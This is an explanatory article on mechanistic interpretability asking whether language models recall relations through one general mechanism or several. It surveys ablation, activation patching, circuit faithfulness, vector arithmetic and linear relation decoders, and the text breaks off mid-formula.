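# Do language models use one general algorithm or several task-specific mechanisms for relational and in-context tasks?

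## What counts as one algorithm, and how a model's workings are examined

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The network uses the same fixed parameters, called weights, to answer factual questions, continue patterns and keep track of the people in a story. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations inside the network produce these outputs. One open question in the field is whether a model handles these tasks with one general algorithm or several narrower ones.

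In each of the following three prompts, the model is given an item and has to name the thing that goes with it, but its internal steps may not be the same. The first prompt is "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Poland is". The word "Warsaw" doesn't appear in it, so the model can only supply it from training. The second contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and, a few lines later, a question about Poland's capital, so the model could copy the answer. The third is "Ann loves pie, Bob loves soup, Carla loves plums. The one who loves pie is". Copying alone isn't enough here, because three names are equally available and the model has to keep track of which name belongs with which food, which researchers call binding.

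In a relational task, the answer has a fixed relation to a given item, such as country to capital or present tense to past. In-context learning means doing a task from examples or information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that any text whose earlier parts help predict later ones calls for some in-context learning, even if only to work out what a pronoun refers to. On this view, a few-shot prompt, which gives a few worked examples and then a new one to complete, is a special case in which the model infers a relation from pairs and applies it to a new item. The France and Poland prompt is of this kind, so it is both relational and in-context.

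Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, distinguish abstractive tasks from extractive ones. In an abstractive task, the answer is not in the prompt and the model must recall it from training. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. Capitalisation alone can determine which kind a task is. In one of their tasks, a worked example mentions a silver keychain and gives its colour as "Silver", so the model must turn "brown" in the next list of objects into "Brown", which the prompt does not contain. If the worked example gives "silver" instead, the model can copy "brown" from the list. Of the three prompts above, the one without "Warsaw" is abstractive and the other two are extractive.

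### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models that researchers have taken apart in this way are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. In simplified notation, Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the vector at position k after layer l as

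z(k, l) = z(k, l−1) + a(k, l) + m(k, l)

Here a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m is the output of its feedforward layer. a(k, l) depends on the vectors at position k and all earlier positions, and attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. Which earlier positions a head draws on can vary separately from what it carries over from them. m(k, l) depends only on the vector at position k. A feedforward layer consists of many units called neurons. Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, has 835,584 neurons by the count in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*.

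After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Many experiments measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so an experimenter can remove or replace that output and let the rest of the computation continue.

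### Three meanings of "the same algorithm"

The statement that a model uses one algorithm for two tasks can be a claim about components, computation, or a template. The component claim is that the same heads and feedforward layers perform both tasks. The computation claim is that the same steps turn the input into the output, whichever components carry them out. The template claim is that the same stages occur in the same order, while the contents (which relation, which facts) change from task to task. People often conflate these claims, but evidence can support one without supporting the others.

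Two tasks that use the same model components may not share a computation. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave open-weight models prompts stating which of three one-way links, A to B, B to C and A to C, were present. One instruction asked whether a path led from A through B to C, and another asked whether the direct link from A to C existed. Keeping the stated facts fixed, they slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured the effect later in the model. When the question changed from the path to the direct link, the head's influence on a later head in Falcon-H1-1.5B more than doubled (0.0107 to 0.0238), while its influence on a later point in the residual stream fell (0.0446 to 0.0346). In a related pair of tasks, each asking only whether one particular link was present, adding a vector at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B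 and Qwen3-14B switched which link the model reported, although the written instruction stayed the same. The same heads then responded to different facts. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes heads whose effect reverses sign between tasks, pushing against the right answer in some and supporting it in others, such as naming an antonym.

The overlap between tasks can also be close to trivial. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components common to six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were whole feedforward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. A feedforward block is large, so two tasks count as sharing it even if they rely on quite different features inside it. The same study found much more task-specific sets at the level of single neurons. Whether tasks use the same components therefore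 depends partly on how finely one divides the model.

The opposite can also happen during training, when different components come to carry out the same computation. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia models, an open family with saved checkpoints, through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was indirect object identification, in which the model should prefer "Mary" as the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In Pythia-160m, one attention head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens, then abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. The steps still happened in the same order. Some heads detected the repeated name, others steered attention away from it, and others copied the remaining name.

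The search method can itself produce differences in the components found. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a single copying task on Pythia models and varied only how common the words were. Their search returned different sets of connections for rare and common words. But connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in models above 70 million parameters, a core set shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the performance. The same pipeline did detect a difference in small transformers they had trained to follow two separate rules, which makes the lack of separate mechanisms in Pythia more convincing.

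Two tasks can share a template (fetch the item, apply a stored relation) without sharing all their components. Suppose that for both "the capital of Poland" and "the past tense of sing", attention heads bring the given word to the final position and feedforward neurons then add what turns it into the answer, but the neurons that turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" are not the ones that turn "sing" into "sang". Whether the two tasks share a computation then depends on the level of description. They do if "apply a stored relation" counts as a step, but not if the step is the particular transformation.

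Trained models show something close to this. *Weight Patching* (2026) found a stable pattern across six instruction-following tasks, in which attention heads mainly gather and route information and neurons mainly handle storage and execution. But restoring the neurons located for one task usually produced the strongest recovery on that same task. For factual relations, the overlap in neurons varies. Liu and colleagues identified the 3,000 neurons most characteristic of each of 12 relations in Llama-2-7B. The sets for a person's father and mother shared 2,053 neurons, though many of the same people appear in both lists of facts. The sets for a person's occupation and position in a sport shared only 297.

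Partial overlap of this sort also does not mean that the tasks use entirely separate mechanisms. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines models' tendency to reuse what has already appeared in the prompt. Searches on different relations produced different lists of heads, but the lists shared a core that had an effect across very different kinds of relations.

### Removing and replacing parts

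Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what fails. An experimenter can set the component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts, or replace it with its value on an unrelated input. Liu and colleagues set the 3,000 neurons for one relation to zero and asked the model for facts about people and things that had not appeared in the search for those neurons. Accuracy on the relation fell notably in most cases, but almost never to zero. Zeroing 3,000 randomly chosen neurons made little difference, which ties the drop to the particular neurons removed. Zeroing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the answers for another.

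A drop in performance after a well-controlled ablation shows that the intact model depends on the component, but not what the component does. For example, a head that the model needs for any English sentence will also be needed for naming capital cities. A component may also be active even if ablating it causes no drop, because other parts may compensate. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the right name in the "John and Mary" task, and others take over only when those heads are removed. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, scored both groups by the effect of disturbing them. By this measure alone, the backup heads looked far more important than the primary ones (0.74 against 0.14), because the backups compensated when the primary heads were disturbed. When the researchers prevented this by holding selected later components at their normal values, the primary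 heads scored higher than the backups (1.16 against 0.60).

Activation patching, which some papers call an interchange intervention, replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from a run on another input. In the "John and Mary" task, the clean run uses the original sentence, and the corrupted run uses one in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". A third run repeats one of these with a single component's output copied from the other, and everything after that component is recomputed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the test shows. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value was necessary to keep the behaviour. When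 a model has backup heads, a component can easily pass one test and fail the other.

Patching can reveal more about content than ablation can, if the two prompts are well chosen. Variengien and Winsor ran a model on a story with a question about its city, and took the residual-stream vector from a middle layer at the final position. They inserted this vector into a run on a different story, about Bob in Paris, that ended with a different question. The model answered "Paris". If the vector had already held the answer, the model would have output the first story's city. So at that layer the vector held the request, and later layers looked up the answer in whatever story was present. This is direct evidence that the model follows a template of fetching the request and then retrieving the answer, but it doesn't show which heads do the retrieving or whether the same heads do it across tasks.

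A patch can only expose what differs between the two prompts, so if both ask for a capital, swapping vectors between them cannot show where the model handles the relation "capital of". A patch may also change the output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) discusses cases where a patch activates components that are inactive on the ordinary prompt. The patch then changes the output without showing how the model usually computes it.

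### Circuits and the faithfulness score

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The full set is large. Pythia-1.4b has 80,581 connections between components, on the count that Bayat Makou and colleagues use, and their search kept about 2.6% of them for the copying task. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is left working and the experimenter ablates everything else. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual formula:

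faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full score − empty score)

The score is normally the average logit difference over a set of prompts. The baseline is the score of the "empty" model, in which every component is ablated. If the full model scores 4, the empty model −1 and the circuit alone 3, faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the baseline and the full model's score. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, and it can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than the baseline. Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the aim, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses one measure that rewards circuits for recovering performance and another that penalises any departure from the full model.

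High faithfulness shows that the circuit can support the behaviour, but not that the intact model needs it. To test that, researchers remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) bases its measure of completeness on this test. If the model in the example still scores 2.5 without the circuit, it has lost only 1.5 of the 5 points that separate it from the baseline, a fraction of 0.3, so other parts must be able to produce much of the behaviour. A large loss is ambiguous, because the circuit may contain parts that every task needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues account for this by subtracting the average damage that the same removal does to performance on other tasks.

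The number also depends on choices unrelated to the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that faithfulness scores for published circuits, including the one for the "John and Mary" task, change with the ablation method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Even a score near 1 on a strict test does not establish that there is one algorithm, because a faithful circuit can contain separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found this when they mixed two tasks in one set of prompts.

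## Recalling a related word by adding a vector

A language model could complete "The capital of Poland is" by bringing "Poland" to the last position in the prompt and then adding a fixed vector, the same for every country, that turns a country into its capital. Another fixed vector could turn present-tense verbs into past-tense ones. Merullo and colleagues proposed this mechanism in 2023, in an early statement of the idea that one simple operation handles many relational tasks. They claimed only that models "sometimes" use vector arithmetic on "some" relational tasks. They studied six open-weight models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to BLOOM with 176 billion, and ran their most detailed tests on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers.

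### From Poland to Warsaw, layer by layer

The logit lens converts the residual stream into word scores after any layer, to show which word would come out if the model stopped there. Merullo and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Medium at the final position of a prompt that gave Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and then asked for the capital of Poland. The first twelve layers produced nonsense. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end.

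Merullo and colleagues compare this to a program running a function, get_capital(x). In the stage they call argument formation, the argument x ("Poland") becomes the top-ranked word. In function application, the answer replaces it. In saturation, the top word stops changing. When they plotted the average ranks of the argument and the answer across layers, the two lines crossed in an X. The X appeared for capitals, uppercasing and past tense in most of the models, and the crossing came about two-thirds of the way through the network regardless of its size. They included only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the pattern provides little evidence about what happens when recall fails.

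The switch to the answer usually came from a feedforward layer. If x is the residual stream just before that layer and o is the layer's output, the update is

x′ = x + o

This equation holds for every feedforward layer on every task, so the substantive claim is that o barely depends on x. Because a feedforward layer computes o from x, the o it produces for Poland could be useful only for Poland, but Merullo and colleagues claim that the same o also turns "China" into "Beijing".

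### Moving the vector to another prompt

To test this, they recorded o from GPT-2 Medium on a single ordinary prompt for each task. They then replaced the outputs of feedforward layers 18 to 23 with this vector on prompts that gave no hint of the task. A typical prompt was "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The obvious next word is "China", so the model brings "China" to the top of its residual stream, but nothing in the prompt suggests capital cities. If the vector applies get_capital to whatever word is at the top, the model should output "Beijing" instead.

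The intended answer became the top word in 21.3% of cases for world capitals, 53.5% for uppercasing and 7.8% for past tense. It moved up the ranking much more often than it reached the top. The average rank improved from roughly 10th to 3rd for world capitals, and from 17th to 4th for the capitals of US states. Regular verbs went from about 7th to 3rd and irregular verbs from about 6th to 3rd. A vector that only promoted words ending in "-ed" would not have produced the gain for irregular verbs. These averages are mean reciprocal ranks, which average 1/rank and give most of the weight to first places, so the world capitals that did not come first must have averaged well below third.

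The most common failure was that adding the vector had little effect. This happened for about 37% of world capitals, 19% of past-tense verbs and 4% of uppercasing cases. For capitals, the country usually remained the top prediction, though sometimes a wrong city appeared, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium had only weak associations between rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. Tokenisation caused other errors. The model stores "purple" as one token but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple", and "Pur" also begins many unrelated words, so there is less reason to expect a consistent offset between "purple" and "Pur".

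Replacing just one layer was not enough to make the answer rank first. Each single replacement from layer 18 onwards gave the answer a similar boost, which suggests that the model normally makes the change in several small steps in roughly the same direction.

The vector can also change the form of an answer. Without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium tends to answer a question about Poland's capital with a full sentence beginning "The". With the capital-city vector inserted, the model gave the city immediately on 33.0% of prompts, up from 5.6%. For past tense, where the expected form is clearer from the prompt, the gain was only about 4.2%.

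A fixed vector has no room for the fact that Beijing is China's capital, though. A transformer scores each word w by comparing the final residual stream with a stored output vector e_w. Leaving aside normalisation and the attention layers that still run after the replacement, the score is

score(w) = e_w · (x + o) = e_w · x + e_w · o

The second term is the same for every country, so it can favour city names over country names, but it cannot favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. That preference must come from the first term, so the vector for "China" must already favour Beijing over other capitals. Adding the same vector can work across countries only because the rest of the model has already stored the individual pairs in the way it arranges countries and capitals. This makes the result less surprising, and it may help explain the failures on rarely mentioned countries.

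### Removing the feedforward layers

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether models need these layers when the answer is already in the prompt. They compared the abstractive version of the coloured-object questions (answer "Brown") with the extractive one (answer "brown"). The two versions differ by a single character, so difficulty reading the list of objects is unlikely to explain a difference in results. They removed feedforward layers from the top of the network downwards and measured accuracy after each removal.

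Removing 24 feedforward layers (39 billion parameters) from BLOOM lowered extractive accuracy by 17% and abstractive accuracy by 73%, to 1%. The other models showed the same contrast, as did a version of the capital-city task. The logit lens results also differed when the prompt contained the answer. In GPT-2 Medium, "Warsaw" became the top prediction at layer 16 without "Poland" appearing first.

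This ablation shows that the late feedforward layers matter much more for recall than for copying, but many kinds of computation inside those layers would produce the same drop. A follow-up on GPT-2 Medium tests addition more directly. With the top third of the feedforward layers removed, accuracy on the abstractive colour task was 4.5%. Adding the fixed uppercasing vector in their place raised it to 29.5%, compared with 41% for the intact model, while subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%. One vector recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing these layers, which contain about a fifth of the model's parameters. Uppercasing is a favourable case, however, because the transplant also worked best on that task.

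The results are evidence against a single mechanism for all relational tasks. The same model can produce "Warsaw" by transforming "Poland" or by copying "Warsaw" from earlier in the prompt. These two processes depend on different components, so vector addition is at most a general explanation of recall.

### Word analogies and one-to-one relations

The mechanism resembles a well-known property of word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one fixed vector for each word from the text around it. Adding and subtracting these vectors can solve analogies, as in

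king − man + woman ≈ queen

Similarly, Poland + (Paris − France) should be close to Warsaw. The difference between Paris and France serves as o, but a language model computes its vectors anew for each prompt.

Word2vec analogies are less reliable than the famous example suggests. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues review the known problems in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026). The predicted vector is often closest to a word already in the question, and the expected answer ranks first only because researchers exclude those words. Similarity among the three given words also predicts many of the standard answers, without any representation of the relation. The transplant in GPT-2 Medium had a related problem, since its most common failure left the country's own name as the top prediction.

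In a behavioural experiment accompanying the review, the researchers gave 846 analogy problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and plotted the answers in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. The models' answers fitted the vector arithmetic better than people's answers did. But GloVe is separate from the models, so any internal method that tends to produce good analogies could produce this fit.

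A further weakness follows from the algebra. Suppose that two people, x₁ and x₂, are both French, and that adding o gives a person's nationality. Then

x₁ + o = French and x₂ + o = French, so x₁ = x₂

Exact addition would force the model to represent both people with the same vector. Approximate addition could still work if "French" only had to score higher than other words, but it would keep the differences between the two people. A matrix can remove those differences, which is one reason researchers also study linear relation decoders.

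Merullo and colleagues found the limit this reasoning suggests when they tested three relations that are not one-to-one: a person's nationality, a country's official language and the kind of animal something is. On these tasks, the argument hardly rose in GPT-2 Medium's intermediate layers, so the X pattern was missing. Yet the model gave the right nationality 73.2% of the time and the right language 71.2%, so it must recall those facts in some other way.

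Among one-to-one relations, the pattern appeared for turning "able" into "unable", a task on which the model's accuracy was only 12.0%, but it seemed to occur only some of the time for noun plurals. A relation being one-to-one therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the mechanism, and nine relations in total are too few to establish exactly which kinds of relation involve it.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the transplanted vector worked well for uppercasing but had weaker effects on capitals and past tense. Merullo and colleagues had chosen the layers for GPT-2 Medium by inspecting its behaviour. The best layers differ between models, so they could not tell whether GPT-J uses a less general solution or whether they had intervened in the wrong place. They also note that other work from the same period described a different mechanism for factual recall, in which the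 model adds facts at the subject's position before attention moves any information to the end of the prompt. They leave open how the two mechanisms interact.

They do not explain why a model would learn to add a shared vector when it could memorise each pair separately. They speculate that a model first learns to copy the subject of the question to the final position, and that later layers then learn to transform the copy.

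### Addition within part of the vector

Later work has looked for the arithmetic in a smaller part of the model's vectors. A vector for "Athens" contains the word's meaning, along with its spelling, capitalization and other information unrelated to Greece. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tried to separate meaning from the rest in Llama-2-7B. They used the weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings to build a matrix that brings out meaning, applied it to the model's vectors, and then tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China. The right word was the nearest match 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unmodified vectors. For capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as the model did when given five worked examples.

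A different set of heads, which copy exact tokens, worked better for changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding". So addition fits both kinds of relation, but in different parts of the vector. It still failed for some relations. The offset from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the offset from "impossible" to "possible", and only a zero vector satisfies that. Addition also did badly on many-to-one relations, such as finding a word's first letter, and on some grammatical tasks the nearest match was often one of the words in the sum, as in word2vec. Feucht and colleagues did this arithmetic outside the model, on vectors extracted from separate prompts. They showed that the model's vectors have the right geometry for addition, but did not test whether the model performs it.

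Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, tested a looser version in six open-weight models. Each prompt contained five worked examples of one of six tasks, such as antonyms or capitals. The researchers took the 30 directions along which the vectors varied most and, for each direction, tried to predict the answer's value from the query's value and the separator's value:

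answer = α · query + β · separator + γ

The separator is the punctuation between the query and the answer, and α, β and γ are numbers chosen to give the best fit. Along the three best directions, the formula accounted for an average of 65% to 99% of the variation, depending on the model and task. When the researchers shuffled the answers, it accounted for about 1% or 2%.

These numbers are weaker evidence for recall by addition than they appear. The fitted answers were printed in the worked examples, so they were already in the model's input and it did not have to produce them. The shuffled control rules out chance, but a direction that encoded an example's position in the prompt could also give a good fit. Lee and Vijayan also altered the final separator along the best-fitting directions. In Pythia-12B, this changed the model's answer every time, while equally large alterations along the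 worst-fitting directions changed it in 10% to 25% of trials. In Gemma-3-27B, on matching products to companies, the answer changed in 9% of trials with the best-fitting directions and 6% with the worst. The test counted any change of answer, so it shows that the directions usually affect the answer, but not that the model adds along them.

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the vector carries the task. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all showed the same factual relation, and corrupted versions whose examples did not. Copying about 70 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions from the clean run into the corrupted run restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. When they copied in the corresponding part of a run on another relation, the model's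 answers shifted towards that relation, while random subspaces of the same size had little effect.

This result and related work on function vectors support the idea that a small, movable part of the model's state specifies the task. The result also suggests that a single direction per relation is too simple an account. Because activation patching replaces the existing values in those dimensions, Tang and colleagues did not test whether adding a constant would have been enough.

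Merullo and colleagues saw both the argument and the function at the final position, in the middle and late layers. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) also compares recall to a function, but finds its parts spread across the prompt. It places the argument at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 14, the function at the relation's tokens in layers 0 to 10, and the returned value at the final token from layer 15 onwards. The late feedforward update from "Poland" to "Warsaw" may then be the last step of a process that began at the words "capital of", well before "Poland" reached the top of the ranking.

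### Why a network might learn to add

Small models trained from scratch partly explain why a network would add a shared vector. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with one layer and one attention head on invented facts. Their standard setup had two groups of ten symbols, and each symbol was paired with a counterpart in the other group. The links between symbols had the same labels in both groups, so a symbol's counterpart could be worked out from its links. The researchers left a tenth of the pairings out of training and tested whether the model could supply them.

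The models first memorised the training facts, then learned to chain two facts together, and only after that could they name the missing counterparts. By then the vectors of the two groups had lined up so that target ≈ source + f, where f is the vector of the token that stands for the pairing. The similarity between f and the difference from source to target rose together with accuracy on the missing pairs. In this setting, adding a shared offset can supply a pair that never appeared in training, which memorising each pair cannot do.

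Whether the models learned the missing pairs depended heavily on the training conditions. They never did when there were only 100 kinds of link, or when the researchers held back 90% of the pairings. Weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero during training, helped in moderate amounts but prevented the models from learning the missing pairs when it was strong. Some models acquired the ability and then lost it. This suggests that not every transformer will learn to use addition.

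Minegishi and colleagues also looked for signs of the mechanism in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They put an invented pairing in the prompt and found that the vectors of paired symbols drew closer together in the later layers as the right answer became more probable. They acknowledge that this evidence is mostly correlational. Their test also supplied the facts in the prompt, whereas Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only when the model had to recall the answer from training.

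Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, derive vector addition mathematically for an idealised transformer with one attention layer. In their model, each task has a direction a, and a query and its answer share another direction b at right angles to a. Apart from noise and meanings that do not matter for the task,

query = 0.1a + b

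answer = a + b

If attention retrieves a from the rest of the prompt and the residual connection adds it to the query, the result is 1.1a + b. The vocabulary word closest in direction to this is a + b, the right answer. Like the vector for "China" in the earlier calculation, the shared direction b already links the query to its answer, and a only selects the kind of answer.

Their main theorem shows that how well such a network learns to retrieve a depends on its training data. When it trains on question-and-answer sentences, the text before the query indicates the task but contains no other query-answer pairs. The network then learns to pick out a almost cleanly, and its error can become arbitrarily small, even on few-shot prompts, which it did not train on. When it trains on the few-shot prompts themselves, it also picks up the b directions of the individual examples, and these interfere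 with the addition. In a simulation, this network's error remained at about 0.2 even after more than twice as many rounds of training. The proof therefore predicts that training on lists of worked examples can prepare a network for such lists less well than training on plain questions and answers.

The derivation shows that ordinary training can produce vector addition under strict conditions, which the 2023 experiments could not show. Each task in the theoretical model has only two possible pairs, every answer is a single token, and the derivation assumes the link between query and answer. Attention supplies the task vector in this model, whereas the feedforward layers supplied it in GPT-2 Medium. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some single-token recall tasks, and they point out that the capital-city vector from GPT-2 Medium does not exactly match that model's representation of the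 word "Capital".

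## Whether each relation has its own linear map

Unlike adding a fixed vector, multiplying by a matrix can give many different subjects the same answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model's recall of a relation comes close to

object ≈ W · subject + b

A linear relation decoder computes an object vector by multiplying a subject vector by a matrix W and adding a constant vector b. Each relation has its own W and b. The subject vector is the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject's name, taken from a middle layer. The object vector is the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. Vector addition is the special case in which W is the identity matrix, so the decoder only adds b.

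In 2001, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton built a system to represent relations as matrices. Hernandez and colleagues looked for the same structure in language models, which were not designed to have it.

### Estimating the matrix from derivatives

The layers between the subject's vector and the answer form a complicated, curved function F. Close to any one point s₀, however, a smooth function is nearly straight:

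F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how fast each number in the output changes with each number in the input. The term in square brackets does not depend on s, so J can serve as W and the bracketed term as b. Hernandez and colleagues computed J and b at eight subjects for each relation, each time using the other seven as worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the results. If F curved sharply from one subject to the next, these averages would predict the answers for other subjects badly.

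The averaged slope was too shallow. On four relations they report, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between subjects as W predicted. They therefore multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, which raised the average agreement between decoder and model from 43% to 59%. An exactly linear function would not need this correction, so the decoder is at best an approximation.

The decoder's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the decoder and the full model predict the same first token. This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. The test covered 47 relations and included only facts that the model recalled correctly. In GPT-J, the decoder agreed with the model for more than 60% of subjects on almost half of the relations. Agreement was about 93% for superlatives of adjectives and 84% to 87% for capital cities, depending on the wording of the prompt, but only 41% to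 46% for people's occupations. A decoder that only added a constant, without the matrix, did worse on every type of relation.

When asked for the chief executives of companies, GPT-J named dozens correctly, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The decoder's worst relations tended to have the names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for a model to encode linearly in one layer, and that it recalls them in some more complicated way.

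To test whether the model relies on the directions that W picks out, they ran the decoder backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". If o is the output vector for Miles Davis and o′ is the one for the guitarist Cat Stevens, then

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

is the change to the subject's vector that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". In practice, they used only the strongest directions of W, because inverting the weak ones amplifies noise. Edits of this kind produced the intended answer 81% of the time, averaged over relations. For almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the decoder agreed with the model. This is possible because the edit only has to make the vector for Miles Davis resemble the one for Cat Stevens, and the model's own layers then do the rest. The edits therefore show that W finds directions that matter to the model, but not that the later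 layers compute W · subject + b.

A further experiment tested whether the subject's vector still contains the true answer when the model outputs a false one. The researchers wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time for GPT-J to complete. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of these cases, while the decoder, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54%.

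### Using one relation's decoder on another relation

If every relation had its own map, a decoder would work only on the relation it came from. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying each decoder to the subjects of every other relation and counting how often it gave the correct answer for that relation. Among the 47 relations from 2023, most decoders did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. The researchers then assembled 79 relations, deliberately including many that overlapped.

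Two relations in this collection are the country that a food comes from and the country that a city is in. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model's vectors for "sushi" and "Osaka" share a component for Japan:

sushi = japan + food details

Osaka = japan + city details

A decoder for foods must keep the country and discard the details, or it could not give the same answer for sushi and ramen. If its matrix also discards the details about cities, then

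W · sushi + b ≈ W · japan + b ≈ W · Osaka + b

The decoder for foods will then produce "Japan" for Osaka, even though no cities were used to estimate it, so one map serves two relations with different meanings.

The results showed such blocks. Decoders for relations whose answers were countries worked on one another's subjects, and so did decoders for several kinds of antonym. Scores between groups that shared no property were zero. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed similar blocks. Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders mostly extract coarse properties, such as "country of", and do not encode distinct relations.

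Some of the sharing is less interesting than this conclusion suggests. The decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because a superlative often begins with the same token as the adjective. In another block of relations, such as theorems named after mathematicians, the decoder only had to pass the subject through unchanged. Decoders for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics scored about 0.65 on one another's relations, but these relations have only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5.

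Human categories do not reliably predict which relations share a map. Researchers expected all the gender relations to form one group, but they split into one group for roles and one for people's names. The relations the researchers had grouped under age, such as an animal's young and a famous person's age at death, did not share a map.

They also tried to compress the decoders. Each matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a tensor network, a set of small arrays that multiply together to produce the matrix for any relation. The simpler of their two designs amounts to

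W_R = P(c₁T₁ + c₂T₂ + … + c_kT_k)Q

P and Q convert between the model's 4,096 dimensions and a smaller number of dimensions. P, Q and the small matrices T are the same for every relation, and only the weights c depend on the relation R. With eight 100-by-100 matrices T, one of the sizes searched, the network has about 932,000 parameters.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than decoders from the 2023 method, which averaged 0.41. The networks had an advantage, because they trained on the correct answers for the whole collection, while each of the older decoders used eight subjects. On subjects left out of training in the larger collection, the networks averaged 0.42, against 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. The compression therefore shows that the maps share a lot of structure, but the structure generalises less well than the reduction in size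 suggests.

In a stricter test, the network had to produce a decoder for a relation it had never seen. It succeeded only when the training set contained a relation so similar that the two relations' decoders were interchangeable. On arithmetic, where the relations were "plus 6", "minus 13" and so on, its decoders for unseen relations averaged 0.96. Arithmetic relations form a regular family, so a new one can be worked out from its neighbours. These experiments give no evidence that factual relations form such a family, in which a general procedure could turn the name of any relation into the right map.

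### Predicting success without knowing the relation

If a decoder mostly extracts what the subject's vector already contains, it should be possible to predict how well it will work without looking at the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, did this for 28 relations in Olmo-3-7B, an open-weight model. They placed each subject in the neutral prompt "[name] is known for" and calculated

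readout = average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

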